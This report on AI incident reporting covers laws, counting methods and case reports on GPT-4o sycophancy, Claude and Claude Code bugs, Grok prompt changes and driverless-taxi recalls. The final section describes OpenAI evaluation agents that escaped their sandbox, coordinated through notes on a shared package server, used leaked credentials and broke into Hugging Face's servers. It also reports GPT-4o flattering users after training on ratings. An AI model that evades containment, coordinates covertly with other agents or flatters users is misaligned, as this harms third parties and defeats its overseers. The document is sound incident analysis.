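Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions came closer to measuring a rate, because the company could count sessions as well as harmful actions. But it covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, so it would have missed agent errors that looked ordinary.

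After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR called on developers to log such events systematically. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to search the training data for similar behaviour during training. Since a developer knows how many training runs it made, this search could show how frequently the behaviour occurred, although behaviour in training may differ from behaviour in use.

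### Reports required by law

Legal duties could fill some of these gaps because they don't depend on a journalist's interest or a company's goodwill. Sidhu and colleagues compare three laws.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
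| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as in California | Set separately by New York |

California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring is covered even if nobody is harmed, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This provision is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring reports of near misses.

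Most of these duties are not yet fully in effect. Article 73 covers systems that the EU classes as high-risk, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postpone the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines will therefore probably have little practical effect before then. The European Commission has published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's law has applied since January 2026.

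Even with all three in force, neither the laptop refund nor sixty wrong refunds a day would qualify. The AWS outage probably wouldn't either, because Amazon restored the service. Lawmakers set high thresholds partly to spare companies and authorities a flood of reports. As a result, an authority may never hear about small harms that add up to a large one.

Early reports may also contain little about causes. Under the Commission's draft template, companies first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive root cause in a final report. The template also requests an end date but doesn't define when an incident ends, so two companies could report very different durations for the same incident. The shop's incident, for example, could end when a manager deletes the ban on questions or weeks later, when the last customer has returned the money.

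McGregor wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026) that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute legally required reports at scale did not yet exist. The laws have so far added little for outside researchers to study.

### Why near misses are mostly missing

Near misses are more common than harmful incidents in most safety-critical work, and people can learn from them without the harm. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

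McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, blames legal liability for much of companies' silence about incidents. A company that writes an honest account of how its product caused harm may have to hand it to the other side in a lawsuit. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly two thousand similar suits were pending. Companies keep complaints, bug reports and lists of flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. He suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because companies and authorities have decades of practice sharing those.

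This argument seems weaker for near misses, since nobody can claim damages for harm that didn't happen. But if someone is hurt later, a record of the near miss could prove that the company already knew about the danger, so a cautious lawyer may still advise against keeping one.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared incident database from public reports and their policyholders' private ones. It also proposes that the US government run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its main precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice data and used it to make care safer. Anonymity may be harder to achieve for AI, however. Trout and colleagues say that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a detailed report could easily reveal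 whose model was involved.

Automated checks may be a more practical source of incident records because they don't depend on anyone volunteering a report. Each time a scaffold blocks an action as dangerous, it can save the request, the reason for the block and the context. Some of these blocks will be false alarms, so someone has to review a sample.

### Why a count is not an error rate

A database entry exists only if a system made an error, someone noticed it and someone reported it. For errors that people report one at a time, the number of entries is therefore:

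reported incidents = uses × errors per use × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a company's agent handles a million refunds in a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Customers notice a fifth of the errors, and one in twenty of those is reported, which makes ten reports. The next year, the agent handles two million refunds and gets one in 2,000 wrong. Customers again notice a fifth of the errors, but journalists have taken an interest, and three in twenty of the noticed errors are now reported, which makes thirty reports. Anyone who saw only the database of reports would think the agent had become much worse, although its error rate had halved.

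Service logs have the same problem. Chen and colleagues found that after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft had almost ten times as many AI incidents as in the GPT-3.5 period. They attribute this to the arrival of millions of users, which is probably right, but without the number of requests, we can't tell whether incidents per request rose or fell. Similarly, 75% of the incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' study involved models that weren't designed for multi-step reasoning. Those models were less reliable than the others if they handled 50% of the requests, but more reliable if they handled 90%.

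Trout and colleagues try to correct for growth in usage by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage. This is better than a raw count, but an index built from public reports still rises when people report more. A random sample of trajectories avoids this problem because the reviewers know how many they read.

### One incident or many

Even with a full count of uses, researchers have to decide whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many.

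Merging duplicate reports can greatly change the number of incidents counted. On 10 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets in a row for one outage of its Kimi service. Wu merged duplicates like these and reports of the same outage from different sources. For the companies that make AI models, this reduced 5,291 reports to 3,085 incidents.

Comparisons between companies also depend on whether disruptions are measured by number or by total duration. Wu counted disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and a day. Anthropic had 303, totaling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totaling 887 hours. Anthropic looks much less reliable by number of disruptions, but OpenAI did slightly worse by time lost.

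A trend can even change direction depending on what is counted. Suppose a supplier rents the same refund agent to many shops. In the first year, the agent has 20 defects, and each causes 10 wrong refunds at each of 5 shops. In the second year, more careful testing reduces the number of defects to 10, and faster rollback limits each defect to 4 wrong refunds per shop. But the supplier now has more customers, so each defect reaches 30 shops. The number of defects falls by half, while the total number of wrong refunds rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

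| What counts as one incident | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect | 20 | 10 | Down 50% |
| A defect in one shop | 100 | 300 | Up 200% |
| A wrong refund | 1,000 | 1,200 | Up 20% |

All three counts are correct. The supplier's engineers can use the number of defects to judge how much there is to repair, while the number of wrong refunds comes closest to measuring the harm. Defects became less common, but the average defect caused 120 wrong refunds in the second year, up from 50 in the first. Researchers could calculate any of these figures from a database that stored the defect, the number of deployments and the number of people affected as separate fields.

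Someone still has to decide which incidents share a defect. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) suggests grouping two incidents together if the same mechanism would detect or prevent both. The mechanism must be concrete, so "be more careful" doesn't count. This approach is useful because outsiders can often think of a remedy without knowing the exact cause.

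But the grouping depends on which remedy is considered. A rule that compares refunds with deliveries would stop both a misread "last order" and a mistyped order number, as long as the wrongly chosen item had not arrived, so the two errors would belong in the same group. Letting the agent ask a follow-up question would prevent only the misreading, which would put them in separate groups. Two databases would need to use the same list of remedies before their totals could be compared.

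Insurers have to settle the same question in their contracts. An aggregation clause defines when related losses count as one event, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurance policies for AI specify what links the losses. Suppose the shop's policy covers losses above the first £500 of each event, and a single defect causes sixty wrong refunds of £30. The insurer pays nothing if each refund counts as a separate event, but pays £1,300 of the £1,800 total if the defect counts as the event.

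## Case reports: one defect reaches every user or vehicle

Companies and regulators have published enough dates to reconstruct the timelines of several shared defects in chatbots, a coding agent and driverless taxis. In many of these cases, the company took longer to recognise the defect than to remove it, and outsiders noticed the problem before the company understood it. Several repairs also failed or exposed another fault.

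Five times describe each case, as far as the documents give them:

- introduced: when the defect entered the live system;
- first signal: the earliest recorded sign of trouble;
- recognised: when staff understood that the system had a defect;
- decision: when the company chose to restrict, reverse or repair it;
- fixed for all: when the company finished applying the repair everywhere, whether or not the repair worked.

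### GPT-4o: a training change

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

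Most of OpenAI's checks found no problem. The update generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

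Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The test results were good, and OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The testers were probably the most independent check OpenAI had. The new reward signal and the A/B test both relied on whether users liked the answers, so a model trained to please users was likely to pass the test. In beta-factor terms, the error and the failure to catch it had a common cause.

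After the launch, OpenAI monitored user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, and the prompt change limited the harm in the meantime.

Unlike many deployers, OpenAI had a written standard for the behaviour it wanted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy. But nobody had turned that section into a test that could stop a launch. OpenAI has since promised to add one and to let behaviour problems block a release even when metrics look good.

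### Claude: three faults in the servers

Bugs in the software or chips that run a model can make its answers worse without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

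On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some answers. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug came from an attempt to fix an earlier one. To generate text, the server calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one of the likely ones at random. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround after finding that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, engineers fixed a mismatch in numerical precision that they thought was the cause, and removed the workaround.

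But the workaround had also hidden a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chips process together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, which seems sensible when reversing it has little downside.

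Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and spot checks and released them to small groups first, but these checks missed the bugs. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged run could still end with the right answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported.

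A rough calculation shows how noise can hide a routing error. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, and half of the answers there that would have been correct are wrong instead, the score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. If 16% of the questions were misrouted, the score would fall by about 6.4 points. That drop is easy to detect, but only if the test questions go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

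Anthropic began deploying the routing repair on 4 September. On 12 September, its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed a mitigation for every cause and no ongoing problems. The repair was not fully deployed on Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or on Amazon's until 18 September.

### Claude Code: three changes to the scaffold

Seven months later Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a similar account of its coding agent. Again three changes overlapped, but this time they were in the scaffold and its settings.

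On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Users had complained that long thinking made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results with much less delay, and Anthropic judged this a good trade. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and on 7 April it restored the higher default.

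On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make sessions cheaper to resume after an hour's break by deleting the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices.

This bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

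On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed that the new line had lowered results by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Investigators also tested whether AI code review could have caught the March bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew was in the code, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The result suggests that a reviewer needs to see the other parts of the system that a change affects.

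### Grok: changed instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began giving unprompted replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the fault, and Grok was answering normally again after a few hours.

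xAI did not say who had made the change or how they had avoided review. The Decoder (2025) points out that the company had given the same explanation, an unauthorised change, for an incident in February. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI (2025) traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok normally received. Engineers removed lines, tested the effect and identified three instructions that mattered: not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of a post, and to keep the reply engaging. As a result, Grok tended to continue the hate in threads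 with hateful posts.

xAI tests each new model alone and then again with Grok's prompt and tools. The July fault came from code that runs before the bot reads a post, and xAI has not said whether that update went through the same tests.

Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but did not switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. They spent some of that time investigating the cause, though they could have switched the bot off first without knowing which line was responsible. The May promise of constant monitoring may have helped them notice the replies, but it did not lead to a quick shutdown.

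### Cruise: one collision, one flawed response

Case reports on driverless taxis have the most complete dates, because American manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A software recall is a formal declaration of a defect followed by an update, so the cars don't have to return to a workshop.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the taxi over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres.

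California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated in its filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Every car in the fleet had the defect, but such collisions were rare enough that road tests could easily miss it.

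Cruise also delayed regulators' understanding of the event. In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted sending NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging.

### Waymo: repeated recalls

Waymo owns its driverless taxis and knows which software each one runs. Its first recall of 2025 concerned collisions with gates and chains. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the regulator had found seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo was already working on the problem and had updated every car by 26 December 2024, but it did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025, when it did so to meet its reporting duties. The date of a recall therefore may not show when the company acted.

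Waymo's school bus recall is the best-documented case. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop sign extended. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to two parts of its software. One feature lets a car move out of the way if it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a stopped car as blocking the school bus, and the car moved off.

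Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its own monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, but staff linked it to the defect only later. Michigan Public (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a Waymo taxi and a school bus. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour the same month. On 30 October the company decided to issue a repair outside its normal schedule, and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

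The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, according to a memo quoted by School Transportation News. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the repair, but that can't explain the passings on 12 and 14 January 2026 that the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining. Nor can it explain another on 25 March, reported by Talk 1370, when children were boarding. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the repair had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair.

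The later events may have other causes. A car might fail to see the bus's lights, for example, or misjudge which lanes must stop. Human drivers also break this rule. School Bus Fleet reports that six vehicles passed the same stopped bus on 12 January. Waymo reported no collisions from the defect, and its chief safety officer said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. But this comparison comes from the company, and it doesn't show whether the repair worked.

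Construction zones on freeways caused a longer series of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records one Waymo taxi driving past closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall on 8 June, and had updated every car by 29 June.

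The problem continued after that repair too. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises a later filing that lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy.

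### The times compared

A dash means that the documents give no date or do not identify a check.

| Case | Introduced | First signal | Recognised | Decision | Fixed for all | Missed by | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 Apr | Before launch | 27 Apr | 27 Apr | About 29 Apr | Offline evaluations, A/B test | Expert testers, then user feedback |
| Claude routing, 2025 | 5 Aug | Early Aug | Late Aug or early Sep | – | 18 Sep | Benchmarks, small first release | User reports |
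| Claude corrupted text, 2025 | 25 Aug | – | By 2 Sep | By 2 Sep | 2 Sep | Benchmarks, small first release | Investigation after user reports |
| Claude token choice, 2025 | 25 or 26 Aug | – | By 4 Sep | By 4 Sep | 12 Sep or later | Benchmarks, small first release | Investigation after user reports |
| Claude Code effort, 2026 | 4 Mar | Soon after | – | By 7 Apr | 7 Apr | Internal tests | User reports |
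| Claude Code lost reasoning, 2026 | 26 Mar | – | By 10 Apr | By 10 Apr | 10 Apr | Code review, automated tests, staff use | User reports |
| Claude Code short messages, 2026 | 16 Apr | – | By 20 Apr | By 20 Apr | 20 Apr | Weeks of internal tests | Broader evaluations |
| Grok, May 2025 | 14 May, 3:15 a.m. | 14 May | – | – | After a few hours | Prompt review (bypassed) | Users |
| Grok, July 2025 | 7 Jul, 11 p.m. | 8 Jul, morning | 8 Jul | 8 Jul, by 3:13 p.m. | Bot off at 3:13 p.m.; repair date not given | – | Staff |
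| Cruise, 2023 | – | 2 Oct | – | 26 Oct (pause) | Recall in Nov, with the driverless service paused | – | A collision |
| Waymo gates and chains | – | Dec 2022 | By May 2024 | – | 26 Dec 2024 | – | Waymo's safety review |
| Waymo school buses, 2025 | 20 Aug | 22 Sep | Oct | 30 Oct | 17 Nov, but violations continued | Gradual release | Field monitoring |
| Waymo freeway construction, 2026 | – | 11 Apr | – | 20 Apr or soon after; again 19 May | 29 Jun, but incidents continued | April mitigation | Safety committee |

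### Slow detection and slow decisions

The routing bug is a fairly clear case of slow detection. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. Engineers began deploying a fix within days of understanding the bug.

Anthropic took almost five weeks to reverse its reduction of reasoning effort in Claude Code, even though it knew exactly what it had changed and heard complaints soon afterwards. The delay is understandable, because the change had real benefits and some users may have preferred it. Agreeing on a limit in advance, such as reversing the change if complaints about quality doubled, would probably have shortened the debate.

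After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI took two or three days to detect the problem and only hours to decide how to respond. Its most damaging decision came earlier, when it launched despite its testers' doubts. Delaying the launch to find out what the testers had noticed would have helped more than faster monitoring.

The school bus case involved both kinds of delay. Waymo took 38 days from the first event to decide to issue a repair, and another 18 days to update every car. We can't tell how much of the 38 days Waymo spent recognising the pattern and how much it spent writing the software, because it gives only a month, October, for its engineers' discovery.

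Restricting a system is often much quicker than repairing it. On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept away an empty Waymo taxi that had slowed for a flooded road but not stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that on the same day, Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive in flood-prone conditions. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

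Even that response may have been late. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. Waymo's chronology omits this event, perhaps because the recall covers only higher-speed roads.

Waymo's school bus filing records no similar restriction. Austin's school district asked the company to stop driving while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A pause during those hours would have protected children even if the repair did not address every cause of the violations.

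### Staged rollouts in practice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo all released their changes gradually to some extent, and the defects still reached everyone. OpenAI's test on a small group gave misleading results because the company measured approval. Anthropic's routing bug was too small to notice at first. A different change made it grow 24 days later, long after a trial of the original change would have ended.

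Waymo's defect may have been too rare for a small trial to detect. The company knows of 12 traffic citations linked to it over about 51 days, or roughly one every four days across the whole fleet. If citations rise in proportion to the number of cars, a trial on 5% of the fleet would produce one about every 12 weeks. Citations understate the number of violations, so a trial with good monitoring would find the defect sooner. Still, a company would learn more by simulating thousands of encounters with school buses than by extending such a trial for another week.

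Releasing a repair in stages also has a drawback, because the cars still waiting for it have the original defect. Waymo spread its school bus update over 12 days, and the last citation it links to the defect dates from 14 November, nine days after the update began. A staged release is reasonable, since a faulty repair could cause collisions, but it makes sense to restrict the waiting cars in the meantime.

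A rollback avoids some of this risk because the company already knows how the old version behaves. OpenAI could return to an earlier GPT-4o in a day. Waymo wrote new software instead of returning to the release before August, and did not explain why in its filing. The August release may have contained other improvements that it did not want to lose.

### Complaints as a detector

Users helped reveal the faults in GPT-4o, Claude, Claude Code and the May version of Grok. They use a product in more ways than any test can cover, and they notice when it changes. But a defect may not show up in the total number of complaints. If a service normally receives about 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100, a defect that adds 50 will not stand out. Someone who sorts complaints by content should still notice it within a day if all 50 mention Thai words in English answers.

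This may partly explain why the corrupted text lasted 8 days while the routing bug lasted at least 30, although the same investigation found both. Vague complaints that Claude seemed worse could have come from any of the three bugs or from none of them.

Complaints are also a poor way to find errors that benefit users or that users don't see. Many people enjoy flattery, and a taxi that passes a school bus saves its passenger a little time. The people at risk are outside the car, so the school district's reports were a better source than passengers' ratings.

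Acting on complaints can also introduce a defect. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because users had complained about delays, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings.

### Version records

An investigator who knows what changed, when, and for whom can compare the affected users with everyone else. In 2025 Anthropic could not easily link complaints to its recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine server change. Records of changes also have to cover experiments and internal versions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, because checks on a different version can miss a defect that customers have.

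Published records let outsiders check a company's explanation. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* used xAI's public logs to show that the company added a line on 6 July 2025 telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI deleted the line on the night of 8 July. In its explanation, xAI blamed the old instructions and did not mention this line, so its list of causes may be incomplete.

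The published prompt was also an incomplete record. The 7 July update added the old instructions through other code, so a reader who checked only the published prompt could have missed them. A deployer should therefore save the full text that the scaffold assembles for the model.

Comparing prompts can also suggest the wrong cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt before and after the rollback, and looked for differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on 27 April to reduce the flattery, so some of those differences may have been part of the fix. Investigators need the order of the changes and the training record to distinguish the cause from the fix.

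### Repairs that fail or expose another fault

In both Anthropic's token bug and Waymo's school bus defect, one part of the system had a weakness that did no visible harm until engineers changed another part. A test of the changed part alone could easily miss such a weakness. Before removing a workaround, engineers could run the system with and without it on many configurations, including some that never showed the original fault.

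In Waymo's freeway recalls, each repair seems to have addressed the latest way cars entered a closed lane. The April mitigation helped cars respond to closures planned in advance, but in May cars drove between cones, partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Tracking every entry into a closed lane, whatever the cause, would show whether these entries were becoming less common overall.

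Likewise, a date in the "fixed for all" column only marks when the company finished its update. Waymo could reasonably say it had updated the school bus software on 17 November 2025, but it needed months of data on school bus passings to know whether the update had worked. Suppose violations had been occurring once every four days on average. Even if the repair did nothing, two weeks would pass without a violation about 3% of the time by chance, and one week about 17% of the time.

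### What the companies leave out

Companies wrote nearly all of these accounts about themselves. Waymo left the cause field blank in its school bus, flood and construction filings, although it described how the school bus defect worked under another heading. Its chronology of that defect also omits NHTSA's investigation, which began on 17 October, 13 days before the decision to issue a repair. The investigation may have influenced that decision, but someone reading only the filing would have no reason to think so.

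Counts of harm vary with the definition. Waymo reported 12 citations for the defect across its fleet, while NHTSA's November 2025 email refers to 19 documented violations in Austin alone. Both counts can be correct, because police don't cite every violation and Waymo included only citations it linked to this defect.

Like the incident databases, these accounts mostly leave out defects that a company caught early, so they can't show how often the checks succeed. A company could show this by publishing, with each postmortem, how many releases it had stopped at each stage that year and why.

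## Case report: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills, not for customers, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show everything the models could do. The case is still relevant to deployed systems because the agents had working access to a shared software service and did real damage to another company. OpenAI also had to catch them by the usual means, with automatic alerts, on-call staff and repairs under time pressure.

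The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to build a working attack for it. Most of the agents ran on a research model that only a few OpenAI employees could use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public and which also ran some of the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

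The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared service. They then entered Hugging Face using further flaws, along with passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online. OpenAI had several chances to stop them before that.

### From the first notes to the restart

Artifactory is a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install packages without contacting the internet directly, and gave many agents the same login. In May 2026, during training, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own. They were now using Artifactory much like the notes file in the refund story, though nobody had intended it for that purpose.

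According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents had also used the service to reach the internet by 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden connections. The report mentions no action in response. The error was probably easiest to contain at this point, because the agents did not yet control Artifactory and OpenAI was still training the model that later led the attack.

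On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning on its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Under the threat and error model, the staff detected the error but failed to respond. The agents kept control of Artifactory for another eight days, during which they began running their own scripts on it.

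Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Responders who investigated the next day found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had built a fresh copy, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

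This response mitigated the takeover. It also erased the agents' messages, because the new copy started empty. But it contained the wider error for less than two days. The responders had fixed a security flaw in Artifactory, but agents could still leave messages there and still tended to look for ways around their limits. OpenAI reports that the leaders of its incident response did not recognise the message board or its significance at the time. One team had seen it in May and responders had seen it on 27 June, so the information had failed to reach those leaders at least twice.

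OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. The earliest run in METR's records began at about 21:00 UTC, and an agent reached the public internet roughly three hours later.

The restart made the situation worse because it gave many agents access to a service that was only partly repaired. A staged restart might well have prevented this. If OpenAI had run a small group of agents for a day and watched their network connections, it would probably have seen that agents could still get out.

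### The intrusion and the shutdown

By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up new message boards. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next morning the agents used another technique to make a Hugging Face server return confidential data, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

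Nobody at OpenAI had connected its evaluation with an attack on another company. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all those METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR could not establish why, but thinks an unrelated process probably ended their runs, so the largest reduction in the attack may have been accidental.

Hugging Face, the victim, carried out the mitigation. It cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, and contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have them locked out of a customer's environment they were using as a base. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

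OpenAI's evaluations were still running on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of one of the machines that hosted Artifactory.

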